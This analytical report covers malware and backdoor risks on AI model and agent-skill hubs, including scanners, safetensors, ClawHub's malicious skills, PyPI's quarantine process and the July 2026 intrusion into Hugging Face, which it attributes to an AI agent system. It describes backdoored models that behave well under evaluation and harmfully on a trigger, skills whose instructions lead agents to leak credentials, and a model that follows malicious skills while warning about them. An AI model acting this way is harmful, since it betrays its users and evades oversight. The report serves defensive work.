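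The four existing scanners they tried detected between 29% and 93% of the 41. ModelScan detected the fewest, at 29%, but in an earlier test in *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) it caught 75 of 84 malicious models (89%). A scanner's detection rate evidently depends heavily on the attacks in the sample, so operators should be wary of any single figure.

Attackers evade model scanners in three broad ways. They use functions missing from the scanner's blocklist, package files in ways the scanner doesn't read properly, or misuse legitimate features of machine-learning software. Ali and Case tested 29 published examples, and no existing scanner caught them all. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits reports that it uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face and no scanner flagged it. Attackers can also run the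 open-source scanners themselves and publish only what passes.

ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, loads each model, gives it a sample input and records which actions the model itself causes. It caught all 29 examples and wrongly flagged none of the 252 harmless models in the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled. But zero errors in 252 models is compatible with an actual false positive rate of about 1.2%, which would mean more than 1,200 false alarms across the 105,000 Hugging Face models in the larger scan.

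Half of ModelShield's scans finished within 12.3 seconds and 90% within 35.5 seconds, which is fast enough for a large hub to run it on every new upload that can contain code. ModelShield would still miss a payload that does nothing during the trial, so Ali and Case recommend using it alongside static scanning.

### Replacing pickle with safetensors

A hub can avoid much of this scanning by accepting weights only in formats that can't run code, such as safetensors. A safetensors file contains only the numbers and a header listing each table's name and type, so a scanner has no functions to interpret.

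Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, and a neutral foundation has taken over its governance, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of the popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

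These figures suggest that most publishers of new models have stopped using pickle, while many older models still contain it. They don't show a fall from 45% to 9%, because the earlier figure covers repositories of every age. In the earlier study, repositories with pickle files accounted for over 2.1 billion downloads a month. Many people using those repositories probably received a safetensors copy, but repositories containing only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

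Some publishers have good reasons to keep using pickle, which can save almost any Python object. With safetensors, a model with unusual components needs separate code to rebuild it. While pickle remains in use, loaders that allow only approved functions reduce the risk, but they also reject some harmless models.

Hugging Face could reasonably require a safetensors copy for new models wherever conversion is possible, and give existing ones a long deadline. Conversion should be easy for many language models, whose main weights are often in safetensors already. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of such models that included a pickle file only to record the training settings. Publishers could store those settings as plain text.

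A safetensors rule would make model repositories easier to scan, but they would still need scanning. Some repositories include Python code for building the model. Protect AI reports that configuration files and custom model parts can also cause machine-learning software to load code. Many language models come with a template, which contains short instructions for arranging a conversation into the text that the model reads. A flaw in the software that processes templates can let a template run commands. JFrog also lists formats in which code can run when someone uses the model, even if loading it was safe. The fake Privacy Filter did its damage through a separate script that visitors ran themselves.

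Most of these files are short and readable, unlike weights, so the methods that registries use for packages should work on them fairly well.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

None of these scanners can detect whether the model itself will behave well. Suppose someone trains a coding assistant to write secure programs except when the user mentions a particular company. The resulting safetensors file is valid and contains no suspicious function. No single number in it is wrong, because the behaviour comes from the combined effect of billions of numbers. Researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor and the input that sets it off a trigger.

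Testers are unlikely to find the trigger by chance, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers. The trigger may also be an ordinary circumstance. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when the instructions mentioned a certain year. Such models can pass standard safety tests.

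Researchers made some progress on detection in 2026. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for backdoor triggers without knowing in advance what they are or what they do. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It did less well when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, where the output varies. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

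That result is good for research but not enough for a hub. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. Even a 1% rate would produce about 32,000 false alarms across the 3.2 million models on Hugging Face. The tested models also had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models on the hub.

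Other methods examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained small models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger, then found internal patterns that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the triggers were known in advance, which would not be the case for a hub. In controlled tests described in *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple detectors could also recognise when a model was about to misbehave. This would be most useful to someone running the model, who can stop the output, because a hub that only stores the file has no activations to check.

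*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to what a hub needs. Its method produced prompts related to the trigger, but not the trigger itself. For a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but a human investigator would know from them where to look.

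In November, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) suggested that the weights of a fine-tuned model can reveal a trigger directly. If this works widely, it would be well suited to Hugging Face, where many models are fine-tuned versions of a few well-known ones. But the paper also cites theoretical work on planting backdoors designed to be undetectable, so no scanner is likely to find every backdoor.

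For now, a hub could try these methods on its most downloaded models and have a researcher check each alarm. When the file scanners find nothing, the hub could accurately report "No harmful code found", but it should not call the model safe on that basis. Users would still have to consider whether they trust the people who trained it.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A hub's own computers also open strangers' files to scan, convert or preview them. In July 2026, an attacker used this processing to break into Hugging Face. The attacker was an AI agent system, and OpenAI (2026) later said its models were responsible.

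Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the company's dataset processing, one in a loader that accepted outside code and the other in how it handled templates in a configuration file. This let the attacker run code on a worker, one of the machines that process uploads. From there the attacker gained control of the underlying server, collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

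The attacker accessed some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or demo applications. This was fortunate, because an intruder who could alter popular models could do nearly the same damage as one who had hijacked thousands of accounts at once.

Safetensors would not have prevented the intrusion, because it involved no model weights. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, but a system that reads many complicated formats will probably have others. Forkast concludes that operators should audit the software that loads data, since network controls can't help when the flaw lies in local processing. That is right about the first step of the attack, but most of the damage came later, when a worker that should only have been reading a dataset gave access to credentials and other clusters.

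Hugging Face's repairs dealt with that route too. According to Forkast, the company blocked workers' access to the service that gives cloud machines their credentials, and restricted an internal connection's credentials to one cluster. It also rebuilt the affected cluster. Hugging Face says that serious alerts now reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

A hub should assume that any machine that opens uploads will at some point run hostile code. Each job should run in its own disposable environment, with no stored credentials and no connection to internal systems. The job should only be able to read one upload and return one result, and the hub should treat that result as untrusted too. These precautions matter even more for trial execution, which runs suspicious code on purpose. The PyPI administrators whom Vu and colleagues interviewed considered trial execution unrealistic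 for their registry, partly because they would have had to maintain a secure sandbox.

Hubs that use language models to examine malware should also check that the models will process it. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

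## Scanning agent skills and tool servers

Package scanners mostly look for dangerous code, but a skill can be dangerous without containing any. In February, VirusTotal (2026) described a ClawHub skill whose instructions told users to download a program from another site and run it. The program was malware, but the skill's own text contained none.

A scanner can't flag every skill that asks for a download, because many legitimate skills need one. It has to judge whether the download makes sense for the skill's stated purpose. Commands that delete files raise the same problem. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillsMetric* that a command that deletes someone's projects looks just like one that clears out old files. Only the folder's contents and the reason for deleting it show whether the command is an attack.

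An attacker can also spread malicious behavior across several files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill presented as a tool for troubleshooting remote connections. Its instructions direct the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it to a remote server. Troubleshooting tools often do collect and upload files, so a scanner that reads one file at a time may find no clear evidence of an attack. Even a scanner that connects all three files can't determine which permissions the agent will have.

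A skill can also change after the scan without any update on the hub. Snyk (2026) found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched content from an outside address and ran it. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) describes a test in which a security firm published a harmless imitation of a malicious skill in June. The skill passed Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners, then loaded its real content from a link that the scanners never rechecked. It reportedly reached about 26,000 agents.

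Skills also rely on other skills. *Skills Are Not Islands* mapped these connections for 1.43 million skills and found that 60 to 78% of the dependencies on security-relevant skills were only indirect, so even a careful reviewer of the first skill would not have seen them.

### ClawHub's malicious skills and the scanners it added

At the start of February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub without review by uploading a SKILL.md file. The security firm Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on the hub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent that helped with the audit narrates Koi's report, *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), but a human researcher checked every finding.

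Of the 341 skills, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube downloaders and similar tools, often in dozens of copies whose names differed only in a random ending. Each had a professional-looking description that told users to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, the prerequisite stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version came in a locked archive that antivirus scanners could not open.

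The other six skills used different methods. Two were trading tools that appeared to work but had a back door deep inside their ordinary code, where a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count had risen to 824.

ClawHub responded that month by scanning every skill with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the partnership, ClawHub packed each skill into an archive and computed its fingerprint. If VirusTotal had already analysed that exact archive, it returned the existing result. Otherwise ClawHub uploaded the archive, and a language model read the instructions and scripts and described what they did. ClawHub approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw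 acknowledged that a skill that told an agent in plain language to do harm would not trigger a virus signature.

ClawHub also built ClawScan, an audit system that uses a language model to assess the evidence from the other scanners. Unit 42 then looked for skills that had escaped both, and between February and May it found five that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two of the five were advertised as tools for users of TradingView, a market-charting site, but installed password-stealing malware. They used the same false prerequisite as more than 300 of the ClawHavoc skills, yet ClawHub's audit gave one a "Pass" and the other no verdict. This failure is the most worrying because the pattern had been public for three months.

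The third skill delivered malware from the original campaign in a file too large for many scanners to process. JFrog had disclosed it in March, but VirusTotal still rated it clean in mid-May and users could still download it. A hub should hold any upload that a scanner can't read in full.

The last two skills contained no malware in the usual sense. One gave financial advice, but first fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server and instructed the agent to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a token that the skill's operator had bought first, at the lowest price. A scanner would have to analyze the business arrangement to flag either skill.

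OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42's findings prove that the scanners had gaps, but five examples aren't enough to show how often the scanners failed.

On 1 June, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector scanner examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. In July, OpenClaw released the audit system as open-source software, with the same configuration ClawHub runs (*ClawScan*, 2026). Researchers who find a malicious skill can propose a change that would catch it, and a public dataset of scan results is updated weekly. Attackers can test their skills against the same software, but ClawHub probably gains more from the outside help than it loses, given how much its scanners had missed.

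ClawHub has since added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. ClawScan makes the final judgment, and neither A.I.G nor VirusTotal now determines it alone. A.I.G can't read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent releases a fix. ClawHub is right to reject files its scanner can't read, since the oversized file got through a similar gap.

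ClawHub now shows users a risk level, which describes how much power a skill has when used as intended, and a separate audit status, which indicates how they should react. ClawHub needed to separate the two because warnings had become so common. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 31 May, ClawScan rated 25,504 of 67,453 skills suspicious and 206 malicious, together 38% of the catalogue.

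### How many skills are malicious

Koi's audit found that 12% of skills were malicious, but *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed only 0.16% of 98,380 skills as malicious. Published estimates cover different skills at different times and define "malicious" differently.

| Source | Skills examined | Date | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Early February 2026 | 341, each checked by a researcher | 11.9% |
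| Koi, update | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 16 February 2026 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh | 5 February 2026 | 76, confirmed by human review | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two directories of GitHub skills | January 2026 | 157, confirmed by trial runs and human review | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries | About March 2026 | 400, confirmed by human review | 0.27% |
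| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | 31 May 2026 | 206, by ClawHub's automated verdict | 0.31% |

Much of the gap comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc, on what was then a small hub. Without its skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the lower estimates. A single attacker also produced 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. The share of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on how many copies the busiest attacker has uploaded and how quickly the hub has removed them.

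Liu and colleagues studied two directories that list skills from public GitHub repositories, so their January data did not cover uploads to ClawHub. They also used a strict definition of malicious. They searched for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates, then ran each one in a sealed environment containing fake credentials and recorded what it did. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious.

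This is strong evidence about the 157, but the true number was probably higher. Liu and colleagues didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each trial lasted at most 60 seconds. Something like the financial adviser that Unit 42 found might well have passed.

Snyk's audit found at least one security flaw, such as a password left in the text, in 1,467 skills (36.8%). Of these, 534 had a critical flaw, but Snyk confirmed only 76 malicious payloads. The headline of Snyk's article nevertheless calls all 1,467 "malicious payloads", about 19 times the confirmed number, and Wang and colleagues repeat the mistake.

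The reason Snyk found so many fewer malicious skills than Koi in the same week is less clear. Snyk also covered skills.sh, where ClawHavoc may have been absent, and ClawHub was already removing skills. Only eight of the 76 malicious skills Snyk found were still public when it published. Other counts from this period were higher still. Unit 42 cites the antivirus company Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security firm Antiy attributed 1,184 malicious skills to one campaign.

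An operator could reasonably plan for two or three malicious skills per thousand in quiet periods and many more during a campaign. At the quiet-period rate, most alarms from even a fairly accurate scanner will be false, as with packages.

### How well scanners detect malicious skills

Researchers often summarise a scanner's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines its detection rate with its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). The formula is 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate). A perfect scanner scores 1. The scores in this table come from different test sets, so small differences between them mean little.

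| Scanner | Test set | F1 score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best skill scanner in *MalSkillBench* | 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills | 0.886 | – |
| SkillsMetric | 266 synthetic malicious and 2,000 harmless skills | 0.63 | About 5% |
| MalSkills | 200 real skills, malicious and harmless | 0.93 | 5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills | 0.79 | 55% |
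| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | The same 140 skills | 0.72 | 67% |

A respectable F1 score can hide a high false-alarm rate. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner had an F1 score of 0.79 and caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills, but it also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 37,000 skills on a hub the size of ClawHub. Adding a language model lowered the detection rate to 85% and produced even more false alarms. Sixty harmless skills are a small sample, but even a much lower false-alarm rate would be too high for blocking uploads.

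*MalSkillBench* tests the broadest range of attack types. An AI system built known attacks on packages and language models into harmless skills. A coding agent then loaded each skill in a sealed environment, and the skill entered the benchmark only if the harmful behaviour occurred. Code attacks passed this check 94.5% of the time and prompt injections 75.8%, which suggests that attackers can't count on persuading the agent.

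The strongest skill scanner caught 98.4% of the attacks through code but did far worse on prompt injection and on attempts to take control of the agent. Tools designed to scan packages or detect prompt injection each missed part of the problem, and some flagged almost every skill. The worst flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

VirusTotal's detection rate varied by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills the researchers included. It ranked near the top on skills that real attackers had published and near the bottom on the wider collection. Two accounts had published 81% of the real examples, mostly for ClawHavoc, a cryptocurrency-theft campaign. A hub that tested scanners only on past attacks might therefore choose one that detects ClawHavoc well but is poor at detecting new attacks.

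SkillsMetric, a scanner that uses only fixed rules and statistics, caught 62% of the malicious skills overall and 93% of those that stole data. It caught five of the 12 prompt injections, and all five contained blocks of code. It caught none of the 11 skills that damaged the user's files. These last two samples are small, but the failures make sense because plain requests and ordinary delete commands contain nothing unusual for such rules to detect.

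When Chen and colleagues ran SkillsMetric on the main instruction files of 138,133 real skills, it flagged 1.75% of them. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools. But SkillsMetric processed 142 skills a second, so a hub could use it to decide which skills need a slower check.

MalSkills, Wang and colleagues' scanner, traces how information moves between a skill's files. In the troubleshooting example, it would connect the credentials in the settings file with the script that uploads them. It had a 5% false positive rate on the benchmark but did better on real registries. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and the researchers confirmed 400 as malicious. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15% of the harmless skills. The benchmark's harmless skills were probably harder to classify than typical ones. Nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed, and the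 registries had not yet confirmed the 400 when the paper appeared.

A hub may not need a large commercial model to scan skills. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built around small language models that can run on the hub's own computers. Conventional tools first collect suspicious passages from all the files. The model then works out what the skill is for and which powers it should need, and judges whether the passages fit that purpose. This division of work improved the F1 scores of all five small models tested, on all three test sets.

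SkillLite scored 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* and 0.966 on another benchmark, but only 0.807 on a set built around the real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. Results on synthetic attacks may therefore be too optimistic. Each check took about 27 seconds on *MalSkillBench*, so rescanning ClawHub's 68,096 skills one at a time would take roughly 22 days. A hub could do it daily by running 22 copies in parallel.

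### When scanners disagree

ClawHub has run several scanners on the same skills, and the scanners often disagree. Xiong and Zhang compared three of them on 61,990 skills and found disagreement on 23,702, or 38%.

Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal recognises known malware in a skill's files, whereas SkillSpector warns about excessive powers and risky instructions. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. But SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub rated merely suspicious.

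That explanation is plausible, but the data can't show which scanner is right. ClawHub's language model received the scanners' results as input, so a VirusTotal alarm may itself have led to a "malicious" rating.

In a more independent check by Xiong and Zhang, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided that 69 deserved human review. Individual scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of such skills, after adjustment for how the researchers chose the sample. "Deserves review" is a much broader category than "malicious", so the scanners did not necessarily miss that many attacks. The sample also came from just 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover. Still, a hub that used any one of these scanners to choose skills for review would miss many that experienced reviewers would want to see.

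Requiring scanners to agree would make this worse. In the data from Koc and colleagues, 81.9% of the flagged skills had an alarm from only one scanner, so a rule that required two alarms would ignore most of them. Blocking every flagged skill would remove thousands of harmless ones. A hub can immediately block any skill that a scanner identifies as known malware, and use the other alarms to decide what a stronger model or a person should examine next.

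*Context Matters* (2026) rechecks flagged skills by comparing them with the documentation and code in the same GitHub repository. A skill that handles cloud passwords is more credible inside an established project for managing cloud servers than in an otherwise empty repository. But attackers can copy a real project to make a skill look credible, so a matching repository should lower a flagged skill's priority for review, not exempt it.

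### MCP servers and the marketplaces that list them

Many MCP marketplaces appear to check uploads less than ClawHub does. In research published in April 2026, the security company OX Security submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to eleven of them. According to the company's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, nine accepted it without review and only GitHub's registry blocked it. The outcome at the eleventh is not explained.

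The test measured only what happened at submission, not whether a marketplace later removed the server or whether anyone would have installed it. But the result agrees with *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which found that registries did not properly vet submissions, allowing attackers to hijack servers.

If users install a server as a package, the marketplace can apply the package scanners described earlier and scan the server's tool descriptions as it would a skill. If the server runs on its publisher's machines, the marketplace has no code to scan, and the publisher can change the server's behaviour without notifying anyone. Koc and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks in which a publisher alters a tool's description after users have come to trust the tool.

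A marketplace can at least save the tool descriptions it approved, fetch them again regularly and suspend the listing if they change without a declared update. These checks won't reveal what the server does with the data it receives, so for remote servers the marketplace should tell users that it has checked only the descriptions.

### Checks on the hub and on the user's machine

Whenever a publisher updates a skill, the hub should scan the whole skill again, because one new line in a settings file can make an old script dangerous. It should also show reviewers what has changed and whether the skill now requires more permissions. Reviewers should look closely at an update that makes a weather skill read saved passwords, even if no scanner flags it as malware.

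The hub can also follow a skill's dependencies and links. Rescanning the skill's own files every day can catch malware that antivirus companies have only just identified, but it can't detect changes to instructions that the skill links to. To detect those, the hub would have to save a copy of the linked instructions and compare it with the current version. Requiring publishers to include all instructions in the skill itself would be simpler. Snyk's audit found that only 2.9% of ClawHub skills ran outside content, so the rule would inconvenience few publishers. Skills that read live data, such as news or prices, would need an exception, which the hub could limit to data that the agent doesn't treat as instructions.

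Trial runs with fake credentials, like those Liu and colleagues used, can catch behaviour that is hard to recognise in a skill's text. But the hub has to guess what users will ask for, and it tests the skill with only one agent and one set of permissions. An outside server may also send harmless content during the trial and switch to harmful content later.

Only the user's machine has a record of what the agent received and did in a real session. Software there can log the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the addresses it contacted. Unit 42 recommends comparing outgoing connections with the skill's documentation and treating any difference as a warning sign. Hubs could make this easier by requiring publishers to provide a machine-readable list of the addresses their skills need.

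The agent's own language model may also detect an attack, but it does not always stop following the instructions. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 150 malicious skills in a sealed environment. It detected the threat in 69% of the runs but refused outright in only 11%, and it often warned about the danger while following some of the instructions. It leaked a planted credential once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on a wider set of attacks, leaked a credential in 12 of 236 runs. Newer models may well do better, but a user's machine still needs controls that work when the model detects a threat and continues anyway.

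## Taking reports and removing uploads quickly

Scanners miss some malicious uploads, so hubs also depend on people to report them. The exposure window, the time from when a malicious upload is published until the hub blocks it, has three stages.

The first stage lasts until someone reports the upload. Its length depends mostly on outsiders: researchers who scan new uploads, maintainers who see a release they didn't make, and users whose machines behave oddly. A hub can help them by listing new uploads promptly in a feed and making its report form easy to find. The second stage lasts until someone at the hub decides what to do. Its length depends on who is on duty and how sure they want to be. The third stage, carrying out the decision, should take seconds. But the tools available also affect how long the decision takes, because an administrator who can only delete a project permanently will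 reasonably want more evidence first.

### How PyPI handles a report

In 2023, PyPI still took malware reports by email, which went to its four administrators. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* counts 1,303 email threads from early March to mid-August of that year. Several researchers might report the same package, and the administrators answered each of them. When it received funding for a better system, PyPI (2023) explained that email also made it hard to measure how quickly staff removed malware and impossible to automate removals.

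PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) describes the new system, which put a "Report project as malware" button on every project's page. Only logged-in users can see the button, so administrators can trace abusive reports to an account. In *Reporting a security issue*, PyPI asks for the project's address, an explanation of the problem and a link to the suspicious lines of code, so administrators don't have to search the whole package.

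PyPI also lets selected security researchers submit reports directly from their own software. These trusted reporters send many of the reports PyPI receives. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the system's first months, counts 76 people who had sent reports, including three who had sent more than 200 each.

A report now goes through these steps:

1. A user or a trusted reporter submits it.
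2. PyPI's software gives more weight to reports from trusted reporters. If the reports carry enough weight together, the software quarantines the project automatically. Otherwise, the project stays available until an administrator reads the reports.
3. During quarantine, nobody can install the project and its owner can't change it. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* requires any package index that uses this status to refuse both downloads and new uploads.
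4. An administrator examines the files and the publisher's history.
5. The administrator either deletes the project, often with a ban on reusing its name, or releases it from quarantine with its files and history intact.

Before PyPI introduced quarantine, its administrators could only delete a project, which was almost impossible to undo. A reversible first step is much better, because they often handle reports from a phone at night or on holiday. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and released only one. That project contained obfuscated code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed it after administrators contacted them. People chose all of the quarantined projects, so this record is weak evidence of how often automatic quarantine would make mistakes.

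When PyPI first proposed automatic quarantine, it suggested two possible thresholds: reports from two trusted reporters, or from one trusted reporter and one ordinary user. Reports from additional ordinary users would not have counted. PyPI was using an automatic system by March 2026 but had not published its exact rules. The PSF, the foundation that runs PyPI, has since listed automatic quarantine among its next steps, so the rules may still be changing.

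### What the response times measure

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took four days (PyPI's review of the year).

Earlier figures are not directly comparable. In 2023, PyPI answered most emailed reports within about eight hours, but that calculation left out long exchanges and the seven slowest replies. After PyPI moved to a shared inbox in September 2023, the share of reports answered within an hour rose from 68% to 80%, and the share that waited more than 12 hours fell from 10% to zero. But the share answered within 15 minutes also fell, from 53% to 40%, so the inbox probably helped mainly by stopping administrators from overlooking messages. The later sample contained only 31 conversations, however.

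PyPI was already resolving over 90% of issues within a day by mid-2024, and that share has hardly changed since, though the workload has grown a good deal. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 2,800 malware reports in the year to May 2026. According to bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap*, new packages have roughly tripled to about 24,000 a month, while PyPI still has a single full-time safety engineer.

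PyPI administrators spent less than a minute on over 95% of the issues they resolved within a day in 2023 and 2024. Most of the delay must therefore have come from waiting for an administrator rather than from examining the code. PyPI's charts showing faster responses in that period exclude nights and weekends, when waits are longest. One report over the 4 July holiday weekend waited just over four days. Attackers can choose when to publish, so a hub should include nights and weekends in its figures.

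All these response times are measured from the report, so if an administrator removes malware an hour after it is first reported, that counts as a one-hour response even if the malware had been on PyPI for six months. The figures leave out malware that nobody has reported. PyPI once charted the time before the report separately, again without weekends, and found that the total time malware stayed online was falling from months and days to hours and minutes.

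Percentages of reports also don't show how many people each upload reaches. A hub should publish separate response times for popular uploads, because a four-hour delay could be harmless for a package with no users but disastrous for one as widely used as LiteLLM.

### What faster action would have saved in the LiteLLM attack

The first report about the malicious LiteLLM versions reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour and 12 minutes later, which was 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload (the times are rounded). PyPI received 13 reports from users during the attack.

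The 119,000 downloads in those 152 minutes averaged about 780 a minute. If we assume a steady rate, we can estimate how many a faster response would have prevented. PyPI did not publish separate times for the decision and the block, so the table treats them as one stage.

| Change | Time saved | Downloads avoided |
|---|---|---|
| First report arrives in half the time | 40 minutes | About 31,000 |
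| PyPI takes half as long after the first report | 36 minutes | About 28,000 |
| Both | 76 minutes | About 59,000 |
| PyPI quarantines the project at the first report | 72 minutes | About 56,000 |

About 62,000 downloads happened before the first report, so even an instant response would not have prevented them. Preventing them would have required someone to notice the malware sooner, or more users to set their installers to ignore very new versions. These figures are download counts and don't measure how many users were harmed.

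If PyPI had responded four hours after the first report, it would still have matched its response time for two-thirds of the reports in 2025, but users would have downloaded the malicious versions about 250,000 times.

A few days later, the same group of attackers published malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python library for a phone and messaging service. This time PyPI quarantined the project automatically, but the response was slower. The first report came 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes after that, so the malware was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

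Automatic quarantine removes the wait for an administrator, but the system still has to wait for enough reports. Telnyx has fewer users than LiteLLM, so fewer people were likely to notice the problem, which may explain the delay. One case can't show that automation is slower, since an administrator might have taken longer to respond to Telnyx. But a hub that adopts automatic quarantine should also alert a staff member at the first trusted report, without waiting for the threshold.

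PyPI responded faster when someone hijacked Microsoft's agent-framework package, which developers use to build AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that the first malicious version appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, a second followed 33 minutes later, and neither was available by about 21:30. The package has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly four a minute, so perhaps 200 people or machines downloaded it in those 55 minutes. The attackers' collection point recorded at most 50 submissions of stolen data.

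PyPI could also have checked for some warning signs automatically. Microsoft normally publishes each version of agent-framework in two file formats, together with a matching version of a companion package. The first malicious version came in only one format and without the companion. A registry could compare each release with the project's usual pattern and send unusual ones to trusted reporters. Honest maintainers change their habits too, so this check is better used to prompt a review than to block a release.

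### Malware that stays online for years

Exposure windows vary enormously.

| Case | Registry | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | PyPI | About 55 minutes |
| 18 phished packages, September 2025 | npm | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| sympy-dev, January 2026 | PyPI | At least 5 days |
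| function-flag, from July 2024 | npm | More than 2 years |

Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* gives the two-hour figure for the phished packages. Developers noticed suspicious activity and posted warnings, the maintainer confirmed the hijacking, and npm removed the versions. Popular packages have many users who might notice and report a problem. In the table, the short windows are all for hijacked projects that already had users, while the long ones are for packages the attackers created themselves.

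One of these, sympy-dev, copied the description of a well-known mathematics library and installed a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. It had more than 1,100 downloads after five days and was still available, according to The Hacker News.

The package function-flag was part of a campaign called MALFEX. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) describes one attacker who had published 12 packages since August 2023, eight of them malicious. The malware stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets or gave the attacker control of the victim's Windows computer. Three of the eight were still on npm on 7 October 2026, including function-flag, which accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads.

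At LiteLLM's download rate, 37,419 downloads would have taken 48 minutes. An operator with limited staff should therefore respond first to reports about popular projects, but even a fast response team can't act on packages like function-flag until someone finds them. To find them, a hub needs to rescan old uploads when its scanners improve and look for more malicious uploads whenever it confirms one.

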